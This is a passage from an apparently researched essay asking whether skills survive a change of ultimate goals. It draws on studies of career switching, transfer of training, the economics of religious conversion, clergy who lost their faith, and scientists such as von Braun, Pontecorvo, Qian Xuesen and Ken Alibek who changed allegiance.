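The students' results after admission are better evidence of skill. At any given time, those who had made an average change of subject were 10.7 percent less likely to graduate than those who had stayed in their field, but they published about as many papers and received about as many citations. Gaps in background knowledge may have slowed them down without making their research worse. The committee had rejected some of the weaker applicants, and Xiang and colleagues think the true disadvantages of changing subject are probably larger than those they measured among admitted students.

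Other studies have linked changing subject to greater impact. *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' early papers with their later ones and found that those who had moved further from their original subject were more likely to have increased their citations. This finding and the pivot penalty could both be true. Hill and colleagues compared each paper with the author's previous three years, so they would catch someone who was still new to a subject, whereas over a whole career the same person has time to learn it. The 2021 comparison would also leave out scientists who failed in a new field and stopped publishing, because they would have no later papers. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) describes several more studies with conflicting results, including one in which the most productive researchers rarely changed topic early in their careers but often did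 so later.

Another reason for the disagreement is that citations depend on what other people want to read. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examined scientists before and after 2013, when deep learning, a method of training large neural networks, began to transform artificial intelligence. Those who moved away from their earlier work after 2013 received more citations but published fewer papers, which a study that counted only citations would have missed. They may have published less because they were learning unfamiliar methods, and been cited more because those methods were in fashion.

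The pivot penalty probably includes some loss of skill, but nobody yet knows how much of the penalty that loss accounts for. Students who change subject graduate more slowly, and scientists who moved after 2013 had lower output. Both findings fit a loss of skill better than a loss of reputation.

### How far practice carries over

Psychologists have studied the same question in the laboratory for more than a century, under the name "transfer of training". In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles by telling them the true area after each guess, then tested them on other shapes after one or two thousand guesses. With one exception, everyone improved more on shapes like those they had practised with than on different ones, and some didn't improve at all on certain tests. The exception had noticed a consistent error in their own guesses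 and learned to correct for it, which worked for any shape.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only if the two share elements. An element could be a fact, a habit or a rule such as "I usually guess too low". Gathmann and Schönberg's distance roughly measures how many such elements two occupations share.

Later research has mostly supported this idea. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined the results of earlier meta-analyses covering 21,968 people. They distinguished near transfer, to tasks similar to the one practised, from far transfer, to tasks with little or nothing in common with it. Training in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, raised scores on other memory tests by 0.30 standard deviations. After corrections for placebo effects and for the tendency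 of journals to publish positive results, the gain was 0.19, enough to move an average person to about the 58th percentile.

After the same corrections, far transfer disappeared, meaning that practice at chess, music, video games or memory exercises did not make people better at unrelated mental tasks. More recently, *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* pooled five trials with 397 people who had mild cognitive impairment and found a lasting far-transfer effect of 0.02 standard deviations. The margin of error ran from −0.26 to 0.29, so these trials alone can't rule out a modest benefit.

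Teaching people to transfer what they know also seems to be hard. In *Teaching for near Transfer*, Jerrim (2025) used data on 280,000 primary school pupils to study maths lessons that connect new problems to old ones and compare cases with the same underlying structure. He found no evidence that pupils taught this way were better at problems outside their national curriculum. The study was not an experiment, so it can't show that such lessons never work.

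Most of this research is about whether practice makes people better in general, which is a slightly different question from whether their skills are useful in a new career. An accountant who becomes a teacher needs some of the things she did as an accountant, such as explaining figures to confused clients, to be useful in a classroom, whether or not bookkeeping improved her memory. Sala and colleagues note that experts seem to perform significantly worse even when they move to another branch of their own field, which is closer to her situation.

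Narrow transfer may be compatible with Wentworth's picture of a planner that can be pointed at almost anything. Benito, for example, did decent work on dozens of jobs he had never done before. Sala and colleagues explain people like him by suggesting that some people learn faster and process information better, whatever they are working on. If so, Benito didn't need to transfer much skill from one job to the next. Armstrong also expected this kind of general ability to survive a change of goals, and research on training gives no reason to doubt that it would.

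The research suggests that a test of whether converts keep their skills has to use closely matched tasks before and after conversion. If people can lose much of the benefit of practice when a rectangle becomes a circle, a convert's work may be less familiar than it looks. A lawyer who joins a church and starts giving sermons still speaks in public, but she no longer has a judge to persuade, an opponent to answer or a file of evidence to draw on. If her first sermons are poor, the new task may be the entire reason.

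### When a change of values leads to a change of career

People who change career because their values changed should lose more skill than people who move the same distance for other reasons if the co-formation view is right, and about the same amount if the swappable-goal view is right. None of these studies of workers and scientists compares the two groups, because none recorded whether the people who moved had changed what they ultimately wanted.

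The closest comparison is between voluntary and involuntary moves. Gathmann and Schönberg separated German workers who went straight from one job to another, most of whom probably chose to move, from those who first became unemployed. The first group made shorter moves, but distance affected wages similarly in both groups. This suggests that the effect does not depend much on whether people wanted to leave. It is weak evidence about values, since people who leave for better pay and people who leave after a religious conversion both move by choice.

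Gathmann and Schönberg also considered whether workers prefer some tasks to others. Such preferences would explain why people choose similar occupations, but should also make them willing to accept lower pay to keep doing work they like. That would weaken the link between old and new wages after moves between similar occupations, yet the link was strongest after those moves. Preferences alone therefore can't explain the pattern.

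Their argument also shows why wages would be a bad way to compare the two groups. A banker who comes to care mainly about poverty might take a charity job at half the pay because of his new values, while his skills might be as good as ever. Anyone who looked only at wages would see a large loss after a change of values and might wrongly take it as support for the co-formation view.

Graduation rates have a similar weakness as a measure of skill. Xiang and colleagues suggest that some students may both change subject and leave their course because they don't identify strongly with any discipline, or because they like novelty. A student who leaves a physics PhD because she no longer cares about physics has not necessarily become worse at it.

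A better study might follow two groups of accountants who retrain as teachers. One group lost their jobs when their firms closed, and the other left because they had come to think accountancy was pointless and children mattered more. Both groups would have made the same change of occupation, and their pupils' progress would measure their teaching better than their salaries would. The researchers would need to ask about values before the move, because years of teaching might change what either group wants. They would also need to record how hard people worked, since the second group might prepare their lessons more carefully, which could hide a loss of skill.

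Without a study like this, the German estimates give only a rough minimum for the loss when someone changes both goals and occupation. If a graduate converts after ten years in one occupation and takes up a very different one, the change of occupation alone could explain a loss of around 30 percent. Only a clearly larger loss, on a measure that does not depend on how much the convert wants to earn, would suggest that the new goal had caused some of it.

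## Do religious skills survive a change of faith?

A Catholic who becomes a Baptist doesn't forget how to say the rosary, but the skill is of no use in her new church. The economist Laurence Iannaccone published a theory of such losses in 1990. He and later researchers mostly asked how people's existing skills affect which faith they adopt. The answer bears on whether goals and skills are separable.

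### Why know-how should keep people where they are

Iannaccone's main idea is that people get more out of worship when they know how to take part in it. In a 1998 survey of the field, translated into Portuguese as *Introdução à economia da religião* (2023), he wrote the benefit a person gets from religion in year *t* as

*R*ₜ = *R*(*T*ₜ, *X*ₜ, *S*ₜ)

Here *T* is the time the person gives to religion and *X* is what they spend on it. *S* is their religious human capital, which includes friendships with other believers and knowledge of rituals and doctrine. Taking part this year adds to *S*, which makes taking part next year more rewarding.

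Carvalho and McBride (2021), in *The Formation of Religious Beliefs and Preferences*, give a simple version in which next year's religious capital equals this year's, minus whatever fades, plus this year's participation. Someone who starts with 10 units, loses a fifth of them and adds 5 by going to church will have 13. A person who looks ahead will therefore go to church more often than this year's enjoyment alone would justify.

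Most of this capital is specific to one tradition, much as German workers' task-specific skills were tied to certain kinds of work, so anyone who changes faith has to give some of it up. This should make people convert young, and to similar faiths. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman expects to live to 80 and that a different faith would suit her slightly better, by 1 unit a year. Her know-how is worth 20 units when she is 20, 80 when she is 50 and 100 when she is 70. She could still use three-quarters of it in a neighbouring denomination, but none of it in a distant religion.

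| Age | Gain from the better match | Loss if the new faith is close | Loss if it is distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| 70 | 10 | 25 | 100 |

She would gain from either move at 20, only from the shorter one at 50, and from neither at 70. Iannaccone adds that older people have usually had time to find a faith that suits them, so they have less to gain from another move.

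He also expects people to marry within their faith, because a couple who share a religion can combine their know-how. If two people of different faiths marry, one of them has a reason to convert, and the household loses least if the less religious one does.

Rodney Stark and Roger Finke revised the theory in 2000. According to Corcoran's *Religious Capital as Human, Cultural, Social, and Emotional* (2012), they left out friendships and defined religious capital as "mastery of and attachment to a particular religious culture". This includes knowing the words of the prayers, the jokes and when to say Amen. They compared it to a language. Someone fluent in a language has a reason to stay where people speak it, and converts likewise try to keep what they already know. A Christian who becomes a Mormon, for example, keeps the Old and New Testaments and adds the Book of Mormon.

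### When people switch, and how far they go

The timing of conversion fits the theory. *Changing Faith* (Sherkat, 2014) uses the General Social Survey, which asks Americans their religion now and at age 16. Between 1973 and 2012, 32 percent of respondents had moved between 13 broad categories, including no religion. Switching is most common at about age 25, and two-thirds of switchers had switched only once.

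But people in their twenties also leave home, finish their education and marry. Sherkat found that married people were more likely to have switched than people who had never married, and attributed much of the difference to marriages between faiths. Iannaccone's theory predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that people convert to please someone they love.

Moving to a new town helps to separate the effects of know-how and friendship, because people who move keep their knowledge of hymns and scripture but leave their friends behind. Compared with rural southerners who stayed in their home town, those who moved to another rural town in the same southern state had 23 percent higher odds of switching and 58 percent higher odds of giving up religion. The loss of friends seems the more likely explanation, although those who moved also lost some know-how, such as how their old congregation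 ran things, and people who move may be more open to change in the first place.

Stark himself gave friendship the larger role in starting conversion. In the 1960s, he and John Lofland watched people join the Unification Church, a new religious movement. In *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark recalls that converts later put belief at the centre of their stories, but that doctrine had mattered little at first. He and Lofland concluded that "conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". This may not hold everywhere, since Hui's team found that having religious friends did not predict conversion among Chinese participants.

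People who switch mostly choose a similar faith. Moves between Baptists and Methodists are common, and in Sherkat's analysis by generation the rarest move was between Baptists and Jews. But Sherkat's scale treats two faiths as close if many people move between them, so it can't independently show that people prefer close ones. A measure modelled on Gathmann and Schönberg's would avoid this problem by comparing the faiths' prayers, rituals and scriptures.

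Ethnicity also affects who leaves. About 20 percent of Latin American and eastern European Catholics in the United States had switched, compared with 34 percent of African American and 36 percent of Native American Catholics. All of them presumably learned much the same Mass and catechism. Sherkat argues that being Catholic is part of belonging to a Latin American or eastern European community, so leaving the Church there carries a social penalty.

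### What Mormons knew

Most studies have measured people's religious know-how indirectly, for example by how long they had belonged to a church. Corcoran used a survey that tested it directly. In 1967–69, researchers sampled current and former Mormons from ten congregations in Salt Lake City and two in San Francisco. Corcoran analysed the 861 people with complete answers, 13.9 percent of whom had left the church.

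Some questions covered the Bible, such as which disciple denied Christ three times, and people who read the Bible regularly also earned a point on this scale. Two others covered the Book of Mormon, including one on who Moroni's father was. Knowledge of the Bible is useful in any church, but very few churches use the Book of Mormon. If people stay in a church to preserve the value of what they know, knowing the Book of Mormon should increase their chance of staying more than knowing the Bible does.

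Knowledge of the Book of Mormon appeared more strongly linked to staying in the church than knowledge of the Bible. After adjustment for background differences, each correct answer about the Book of Mormon was associated with 72 percent lower odds of having left, and each point on the Bible scale with 37 percent lower odds. But the survey took place after people had left, so they might have forgotten what they once knew. When Corcoran also adjusted for the number of years since each person had been active in the church, the figures fell to 51 and 29 percent, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance.

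That drop is some of the only evidence on whether religious skills last after people stop using them. It could mean that former members gradually forget, but people who drifted away early may never have learned much. Committed members also probably study more, so commitment could explain both why they know the answers and why they stay.

In the same analysis, the odds of having left were nearly five times as high for people in San Francisco as for people in Salt Lake City. They were less than half as high for people with a Mormon spouse as for those whose spouse was not Mormon. They were also over seven times as high for people born into the church as for converts. The theory would lead us to expect the reverse, because lifelong members have had the longest to build up religious capital. Corcoran suggests that people may be more committed to a church they have chosen.

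Sherkat's figures for later generations are also hard to explain by know-how. Mormons born before 1971 were among the most loyal religious groups in the United States, but only 61 percent of those born between 1971 and 1994 had stayed, even though they were younger when interviewed and had less time to leave. Their knowledge of the Book of Mormon was no more useful in other churches than it had been for earlier generations.

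The theory better explains where people go when they leave their religion. Jews, Catholics and Mormons who leave are more likely than most Protestants to give up religion altogether, as we would expect if they could use little of what they know in another faith. Sherkat prefers to explain this by the strong family and community ties in these groups.

### Conversion rates across countries

*Religious Conversion across Countries* (Barro and McCleary, 2024) compares 58 countries using international surveys from 1991, 1998, 2008 and 2018. It counts people aged 30 or over who had moved between eight broad types of religion since childhood, leaving out anyone who had moved to or from no religion. The median country's conversion rate was between 2 and 4 percent in each survey. The rate in the United States was always above 10 percent, Turkey's was zero and South Africa's reached 54 percent in 2018.

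In Barro and McCleary's model, a person's ideal religion drifts over time, and the person converts once the gap between the ideal and the actual religion is large enough to justify the trouble of switching. Conversion was indeed less common in countries that restricted missionary work or marriage between faiths. In a typical country, an extra year of average schooling went with a conversion rate of about 3.3 percent instead of 3. Barro and McCleary think educated people find it easier to learn a new faith, which would mean that general ability helps people change religion while specific know-how hinders them. But the link with schooling was only weakly significant, and it comes from comparing countries, not people. *Human Capital Affects Religious Identity* (Alfonsi, Bauer and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence because it studied cause and effect in Kenya.

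Religious diversity was the strongest predictor of conversion. A typical increase in diversity (one standard deviation) would raise a conversion rate of 3 percent to about 5.6 percent. But for the last two surveys, Barro and McCleary measured diversity and conversion from the same answers, and past conversions help make a country diverse.

The survey counts also suggest that people convert to the religions around them. In the 2008 survey, 199 people had gone from Protestantism to Catholicism and only 23 to an Eastern religion such as Buddhism. In 2018, the counts were 157 and 291. This is probably because the 2018 survey covered many more Asian countries, where a Protestant is more likely to have Buddhist neighbours or a Buddhist spouse, and not because Buddhism had become more like Protestantism.

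### When skill influences the goal

If Iannaccone is even partly right, people's skills affect which goals they later pursue. The co-formation view predicts this, but the swappable-goal view does not, because someone who could take on any goal equally easily would have no reason to prefer a faith whose prayers they already knew.

Stark and Finke count attachment as part of religious capital, and Chiswick (2005), in *An Economic Perspective on Religious Education*, argues that the content of someone's religious human capital in some sense defines their religion. On either definition, a person can't completely change faith and keep the same religious capital. This follows from the definitions alone, so it isn't evidence about whether people lose abilities when they convert.

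Defenders of the swappable-goal view can reply that someone who chooses a church for what they get out of it is treating the church as a means. Iannaccone's theory seems to imply this. Carvalho and McBride trace the theory to a 1977 paper by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who explained changing tastes by assuming that people's deeper preferences stay fixed. A Methodist who joins the Baptists because she likes the singing has kept her ultimate goal and found a better way to reach it.

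I think this reply works for most of the people in these surveys, who switched to a similar faith, often around the time they married. It is less convincing for someone like the apostle Paul, whom Carvalho and McBride mention as the classic example of a conversion that changed behaviour in many areas of life. Paul went from persecuting Christians to spreading their faith, and suffered greatly for it, which a wish to get more out of worship hardly explains. He kept a good deal of his religious capital, since he argued for Christianity from scriptures he had studied before his conversion.

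### Clergy who no longer believe

Ministers who lose their faith but stay in their posts are a fairer test of whether skills survive than most converts, because they do the same work for the same congregation after their beliefs have changed greatly. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the researcher Linda LaScola interviewed five such ministers for *Preachers Who Are Not Believers* (2010). All five were Protestants who mostly kept their disbelief to themselves. The two from conservative denominations wanted to leave but needed the income.

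The ministers who lost their faith could evidently still do the job well enough to keep it. If preaching depended on faith from moment to moment, their congregations should have noticed. But nobody compared their sermons before and after, and ministers whose preaching collapsed would probably have left before anyone could interview them. Losing a belief also doesn't necessarily replace a terminal goal. A minister who always wanted above all to comfort people may still want to, and may visit the sick as willingly as ever.

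Dennett and LaScola interviewed more people for *Caught in the Pulpit* (2013), including some who had left the ministry. Their interviews explain how clergy lose their faith and why many stay silent, but do not measure skill. The best evidence of what former clergy can do is a few public careers.

Dan Barker, an evangelical preacher and songwriter, became an atheist in the 1980s and went on to speak, debate and write songs for the Freedom From Religion Foundation. He now uses his knowledge of the Bible to argue against it. Jerry DeWitt, a former Pentecostal preacher, led church-style services for atheists in Louisiana. Bart Campolo, another former evangelical minister, became a humanist chaplain at the University of Southern California, where he counselled students and built a community much as a pastor would.

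Corcoran's distinction between general and specific skills helps clarify which skills these men kept. Public speaking is useful almost anywhere, and counselling and organising seem to be too. Knowing how to lead a particular liturgy or baptise a convert has little value outside a church. A former priest could probably still say Mass from memory, even though he no longer has a use for the skill.

These three men are well known partly because they succeeded, and all of them found work close to their old jobs. A former minister who sells insurance might find that his sermons were good practice for talking to strangers, or that he was persuasive only when he believed what he was saying. To learn which is more common, someone would have to follow a whole group of clergy who lost their faith and compare them with clergy who changed jobs while still believing.

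## Scientists who changed allegiance

Skill is easier to judge in rocket engineers than in clergy who had lost their faith, because nobody measured the clergy's preaching and anyone can see whether a rocket flies. After the Second World War, hundreds of German engineers and scientists went to work for the countries that had defeated Germany, often on the same weapons as before. During the Cold War, a few Western scientists moved east and a few Soviet ones moved west. If their skills depended on the cause they had served, their work should have got worse when they changed sides.

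### From the V-2 to the Saturn V

In July 1945 the United States began secretly recruiting German specialists under a programme later called Project (or Operation) Paperclip. Nobody knows exactly how many came. Hagmann (2023), in *Physicists as reparations*, gives 642 arrivals by the end of 1952 through Paperclip and related programmes. The historian Michael Neufeld, interviewed for the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), put the total at 1,000 or more by the 1960s. A US government briefing in the National Security Archive gives at least 1,600 by the early 1970s, but that figure includes the specialists' dependants.

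Only about a fifth of Neufeld's 1,000 belonged to the group led by Wernher von Braun, the engineer behind the V-2. The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile and could carry a one-ton explosive about 200 miles. The US Army took von Braun to Fort Bliss in Texas, along with 120 of his best people, according to Time's *Reach for the Stars*.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip* (2007) traces what the German rocket engineers built for the United States. They first prepared captured V-2s for scientific flights, 64 of which took place from April 1946 onwards. In 1950 they moved to Huntsville, Alabama, where they developed the Redstone missile, which was longer and heavier than the V-2 and had a better guidance system. The Redstone led to the larger Jupiter, and in January 1958 a Jupiter-C rocket launched the first American satellite. The group then developed the Saturn rockets,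 which took astronauts to the Moon. Neufeld, in *Wernher von Braun's Legacy*, notes that no Saturn failed catastrophically in flight.

Von Braun's later rockets were far better than the V-2, but rocketry was improving everywhere. The Soviet engineer Sergei Korolev, who never changed sides, launched the first intercontinental missile and the first satellite before von Braun's group put anything into orbit. American companies also built large missiles, such as the Atlas, without directly using V-2 technology. Von Braun's record therefore rules out a severe and lasting loss of skill, but not a small one.

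Neufeld thinks von Braun was no better than many others at designing hardware, but had few equals at managing enormous engineering projects. A change of country could easily have damaged that skill, because it depends on having a team, but von Braun brought more than a hundred people who already knew him and the V-2. The Army also shipped enough parts for about 100 of the rockets. The security analysts who kept up their performance by moving with colleagues had far less help.

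For the first few years, however, the group achieved little, because Congress had no interest in paying for new rockets. The physicist Freeman Dyson, reviewing Neufeld's biography of von Braun in The New York Review of Books, writes that von Braun became a born-again Christian in 1946 and spent several years refurbishing old V-2s. Without knowing about the lack of funding, a reader could mistake this slow period for a sign that his new faith, or the loss of his country, had damaged his abilities. The Korean War changed Congress's position in 1950, and the same people were soon building better missiles than before.

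### What von Braun wanted

Von Braun served Nazi Germany and then the United States, but his ultimate goal may have stayed the same. Dyson thinks von Braun's primary purpose, from age eighteen until he died, was travel between the planets. On that reading, he used both governments as a means to that end, much as a convert who always wanted to feel significant might use a new church.

His choices mostly fit this. He accepted the German army's money for rocket research in 1932, before Hitler came to power. In 1940 his superior told him to become an SS officer or leave the project, and he joined. From 1943, concentration camp prisoners built the V-2 in underground tunnels, and Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of their deaths to the programme. Von Braun saw the conditions there and carried on. In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested him, apparently because he had said while drunk at a party that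 Germany would probably lose the war and that the "main task" was to build a spaceship. In the United States, he soon campaigned in magazines and on television for a voyage to Mars.

Wernher von Braun had good reason after the war to present himself as a dreamer whom the Nazis had used, so his own account of his motives is weak evidence. Neufeld believes that he wanted fame and adventure as well as space travel, and that he became quite loyal to Hitler's government. But his interest in spaceflight is well documented from his teens. If he also had a real loyalty to Germany, losing it did not visibly harm his engineering. This supports the swappable-goal view only a little, because he still had spaceflight, the goal his engineering mainly served.

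His colleague Arthur Rudolph might be a better test. Rudolph was an early and enthusiastic Nazi who ran production at the V-2 factory, and he later directed the Saturn V project. In 1984, facing a legal case over his wartime conduct, he gave up his US citizenship and returned to Germany. If Nazism was once his ultimate goal and he abandoned it in America, his skill at running production survived the change. But it isn't clear that he abandoned it, or that he ever built rockets to serve it.

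### The other recruits

Some less famous recruits also did well. Hans Ziegler had worked on fuses for German bombs and shells during the war. According to Hagmann, he joined the US Army's Signal Corps laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, in 1947, helped to put solar cells on satellites, and ended his career in charge of 400 staff. Gernot Winkler, an Austrian who had studied how microwaves travel through the atmosphere, was working at a distillery when the Americans became interested in him. He went on to direct the US Naval Observatory's time service for 30 years.

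Others found it harder to use what they knew. Editha Karl-Kroupa was a chemist with an international reputation for her work on radium. After she reached New York in 1953, most government laboratories said they weren't interested or expected trouble with her security clearance. Officials wrote to more than 20 large companies, and after six months she became an analytical chemist at Monsanto. The physicist Georg Joos, a former head of research at the optics company Carl Zeiss, went back to Germany after a few years. Hermann Oberth, whose 1923 book on space travel had inspired the young von Braun, also went back. The New Mexico Museum of Space History records that Oberth joined von Braun in Huntsville in 1955 and resigned in 1958.

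None of these people necessarily lost any skill. Karl-Kroupa had no employer, and Oberth was in his sixties. The recruiters also wanted to keep German experts away from the Soviet Union. A specialist who sat in a New York hotel served that aim as well as one who invented something, so we can infer little from the number of recruits about how many were productive.

It would help to know what happened to all these scientists. Harold Zahl, the director of research at Fort Monmouth, wrote in 1968 that 11 of the first 16 recruits to swear allegiance there were still at the laboratory, "all in very high positions". That share is impressive, but Zahl was proud of the programme and didn't say what the other five were doing. Leaving didn't necessarily mean failure. The physicist Kurt Lehovec left for a better salary in industry, where he patented an important method of separating components on a microchip.

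The National Archives hold about 1,700 case files for the whole programme, some of them on people who never left Europe. Hagmann says that nobody has yet evaluated the files systematically. Popular books don't fill the gap. In The Space Review's *Operation Paperclip*, Neufeld complains that a bestseller about the programme dwells on scandals and barely covers what the recruits contributed. Celebrations of the Moon landings dwell on the contributions and barely cover the scandals. Neither kind of account includes much about engineers who did mediocre work and retired.

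The Allies collected huge numbers of German documents, and their investigators wrote more than 3,000 reports, but these were not enough to transfer the technology. Physics Today's *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II* reports the historian Douglas O'Reagan's finding that technology could not be transferred successfully without people who had the know-how. This general finding seems secure. It implies that the specialists brought tacit knowledge with them, and that at least some of it was still useful to a government they had recently been fighting.

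### The Germans on Gorodomlya Island

The Soviet Union also recruited German rocket engineers, but gave them much less choice. At first they worked in occupied Germany under Helmut Gröttrup, who had been at the same research centre as von Braun. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* describes how they redrew the V-2 plans and restarted production, until Stalin secretly decided in May 1946 to move the work and the workers to Russia. Many of them went to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the Soviet armaments minister set up a branch of the main rocket institute there so that the Germans could work without learning what the rest of the institute was doing.

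The minister, Dmitri Ustinov, later reported on the Germans' work to Lavrenti Beria, one of Stalin's closest deputies. *Memorandum of D. F. Ustinov to L. P. Beria* (Ustinov, 1951) shows that the work began well. In 1947 the Germans helped to assemble ten V-2s from German parts and gave "considerable help" with the test flights. In 1948 they produced a preliminary design for a rocket with a range of 800 kilometres. A year later they designed one to carry three tons for 3,000 kilometres, roughly nine times as far as the V-2 could carry one ton. They proposed to steer it by swivelling the combustion chamber, whereas the V-2 used vanes in the exhaust.

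Ustinov's institute dropped the largest designs because they were too bulky and left problems of stability and fuel supply unsolved. The Germans then made simulators and measuring instruments, some of which the institute used. By October 1951, when 166 specialists were still working, Ustinov judged that they were becoming "less effective" and no longer gave substantial help. He blamed their long separation from modern science and technology.

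That explanation is plausible, although it suited a minister who wanted Soviet engineers to get the credit, and the secrecy that cut the Germans off was his own side's policy. The Germans may have been as skilled in 1951 as in 1946 and fallen behind only because Soviet rocketry had advanced without them.

Von Braun's group is a useful comparison because both groups had worked on the same rocket for the same army, and both then served a former enemy for reasons that had little to do with believing in its cause. Von Braun's group ended up running a national programme, while the other made instruments on an island. A change of goals can't easily explain the difference. Money, access and freedom to work with local engineers explain it better. However, the groups were not equally strong to begin with, because the Americans had secured von Braun and most of his senior colleagues.

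Von Braun's idle years at Fort Bliss show that it could be misleading to draw conclusions from Gorodomlya alone. Without that comparison, the Germans' reluctance to serve Stalin would look like an obvious cause of their decline, and the case would seem to support the co-formation view.

### Chemists who changed country but not goals

Scientists who fled Nazi Germany are a useful comparison, because they lost their country, their posts and often their language, but had no reason to change what they ultimately wanted. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) studied 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, mostly because they were Jewish, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

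Between 1920 and 1932, these 26 chemists together received an average of 0.46 US patents a year. In the 1940s they received about ten a year. A chemist in Berlin has less reason to apply for a US patent than one in New York, so much of the rise must come from a change in where they filed rather than from greater inventiveness.

The émigrés' influence on others is easier to interpret. Moser and colleagues found that after 1933, patenting by American inventors grew 31 percent more in the émigrés' research fields than in fields where only other German chemists had been active. The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, so the researchers made a second estimate based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. That estimate was 71 percent.

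Most of the increase came from people new to these fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive. The émigrés' collaborators also kept patenting in the same areas for years. It seems the émigrés still had plenty to teach, even though American employers often treated them badly. The chemical company DuPont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

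By contrast, a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, which Moser and colleagues describe, found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same fields arrived, possibly because they were competing for limited journal space. Both results suggest that scientific expertise can survive emigration well enough to affect a whole field. Neither measures how much skill an individual émigré lost, so we can't use them to determine exactly how much of the decline in a defector's work comes from lost skill.

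### Communists who moved east

Some scientists, unlike the German engineers, changed countries because of their beliefs. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist, had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome in the 1930s, then on nuclear reactors in Canada and at the British research centre at Harwell. In 1946 he proposed a way to detect neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, by looking for the few chlorine atoms they turn into argon. In September 1950 he disappeared with his wife and children, and five years later he appeared at a press conference in Moscow.

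Pontecorvo had some of his best ideas at Dubna, a research town north of Moscow. In 1957 he suggested that neutrinos might change from one form into another, which experiments eventually confirmed. Two years later he proposed a way to test whether there was more than one kind of neutrino. American physicists did such an experiment in 1962 and won a Nobel Prize for it. Pontecorvo had kept the same subject after changing his country, colleagues and equipment, and his later work was at least as good as his earlier work.

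Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant were American electrical engineers who worked on military electronics, including at Fort Monmouth, and passed secrets to the Soviet Union as part of Julius Rosenberg's spy ring. They fled in 1950, worked in Czechoslovakia, and moved to Leningrad in 1956 under the names Joseph Berg and Philip Staros. Their design bureau built some of the first small Soviet computers. In 1962 they helped persuade Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to support a new centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, near Moscow. They lost much of their influence after Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

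These three careers provide little evidence for the swappable-goal view because the men were communists before they moved east. Pontecorvo joined the party in 1939, more than a decade before he left for Moscow, and Barr and Sarant were already communists when they worked for the US Army. Moving east changed their public allegiance by letting them openly serve a cause they had believed in for years. Their skills survived emigration, but emigrating did not require them to adopt a new goal.

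Before they fled, Barr and Sarant were competent enough at military electronics to keep getting jobs in it while secretly helping another country. Proponents of the swappable-goal view would expect this. But a spy has an unusually strong reason to work well, because good work gives him access to more secrets.

### Qian Xuesen in China

The Chinese engineer Qian Xuesen had less choice about changing sides. He came to the United States in 1935, became a leading expert on high-speed flight at the California Institute of Technology, and helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he went to Germany with an American mission and questioned von Braun. He applied for US citizenship in 1949. The next year, the authorities accused him of being a communist, which he denied, and withdrew his security clearance. They kept him in the country until 1955, when they let him leave for China.

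Qian became the central figure in China's missile programme. Its first ballistic missile, launched in 1960, was a copy of a Soviet rocket derived from the V-2. Chinese engineers soon built missiles of their own design, and China launched its first satellite in 1970.

His loyalties probably changed, since he had wanted to become an American but spent most of his career strengthening one of America's rivals. It is hard to say how deep the change went. He may have wanted to help China since his student days, or he may have cared mostly about rockets and gone where he could work on them. American officials had also taken away his option of continuing that work in the United States.

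His task also changed. In California he was mainly a theorist with excellent laboratories and colleagues, whereas in China he had to train engineers and build an organisation with very little equipment. The programme's success shows that he could do this, but nobody had measured this ability before he left, and thousands of other people contributed.

Qian's 1958 article on crop yields is weak evidence for the co-formation view. While Chinese officials were reporting impossibly large harvests, he wrote that sunlight could in principle support yields many times higher than existing ones. This was poor judgement for a scientist of his ability, and political loyalty may have distorted it. But he was writing about agriculture, outside his field of rocketry, at a time when disagreeing with the government was dangerous. Fear or overconfidence could have led him to write the same article without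 any change in his ultimate goals.

### Ken Alibek and the opposite task

Ken Alibek, born Kanatzhan Alibekov in Kazakhstan, was a doctor who became deputy head of Biopreparat, an organisation that secretly developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union. According to his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he believed that the United States had a similar programme and that he was helping to protect his country. In December 1991 he visited American sites and saw no sign of such a programme. He left his post, moved to the United States in 1992, told officials what he knew, and went on to work on defences against biological attack.

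Alibek's knowledge of how the Soviet programme worked was useful to its opponents as soon as he changed allegiance. Plato's Socrates made a similar point when he argued that whoever can ward off a disease can also spread it, though Alibek went in the opposite direction.

However, explaining a weapons programme to investigators is a different task from running one. In his later research, Alibek tried to find ways to strengthen the body's general resistance to infection, but this did not lead to a widely used treatment. He had gone from managing a huge state organisation to doing research with a small team, and most attempts to develop new medicines fail. This change of task could easily account for the disappointing results, so they are not clear evidence that his skill, formed for attack, worked poorly for defence.

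### Which case is the best evidence

The obvious reading of these careers is that technical skill doesn't care whom it serves. Each case has a weakness as evidence for that.

| Case | Did the ultimate goal change? | Was the work the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Braun | Probably not, since he wanted spaceflight throughout | Very similar, with many of the same colleagues |
| Germans on Gorodomlya | No clear sign of it, since they had little choice | Similar at first, then cut off from the main programme |
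| Pontecorvo, Barr and Sarant | No, since they were communists before they left | Similar, with new colleagues and equipment |
| Qian | Possibly, but under pressure | Partly, with much more organising |
| Alibek | Probably, at least in part | The same subject, but the opposite purpose |

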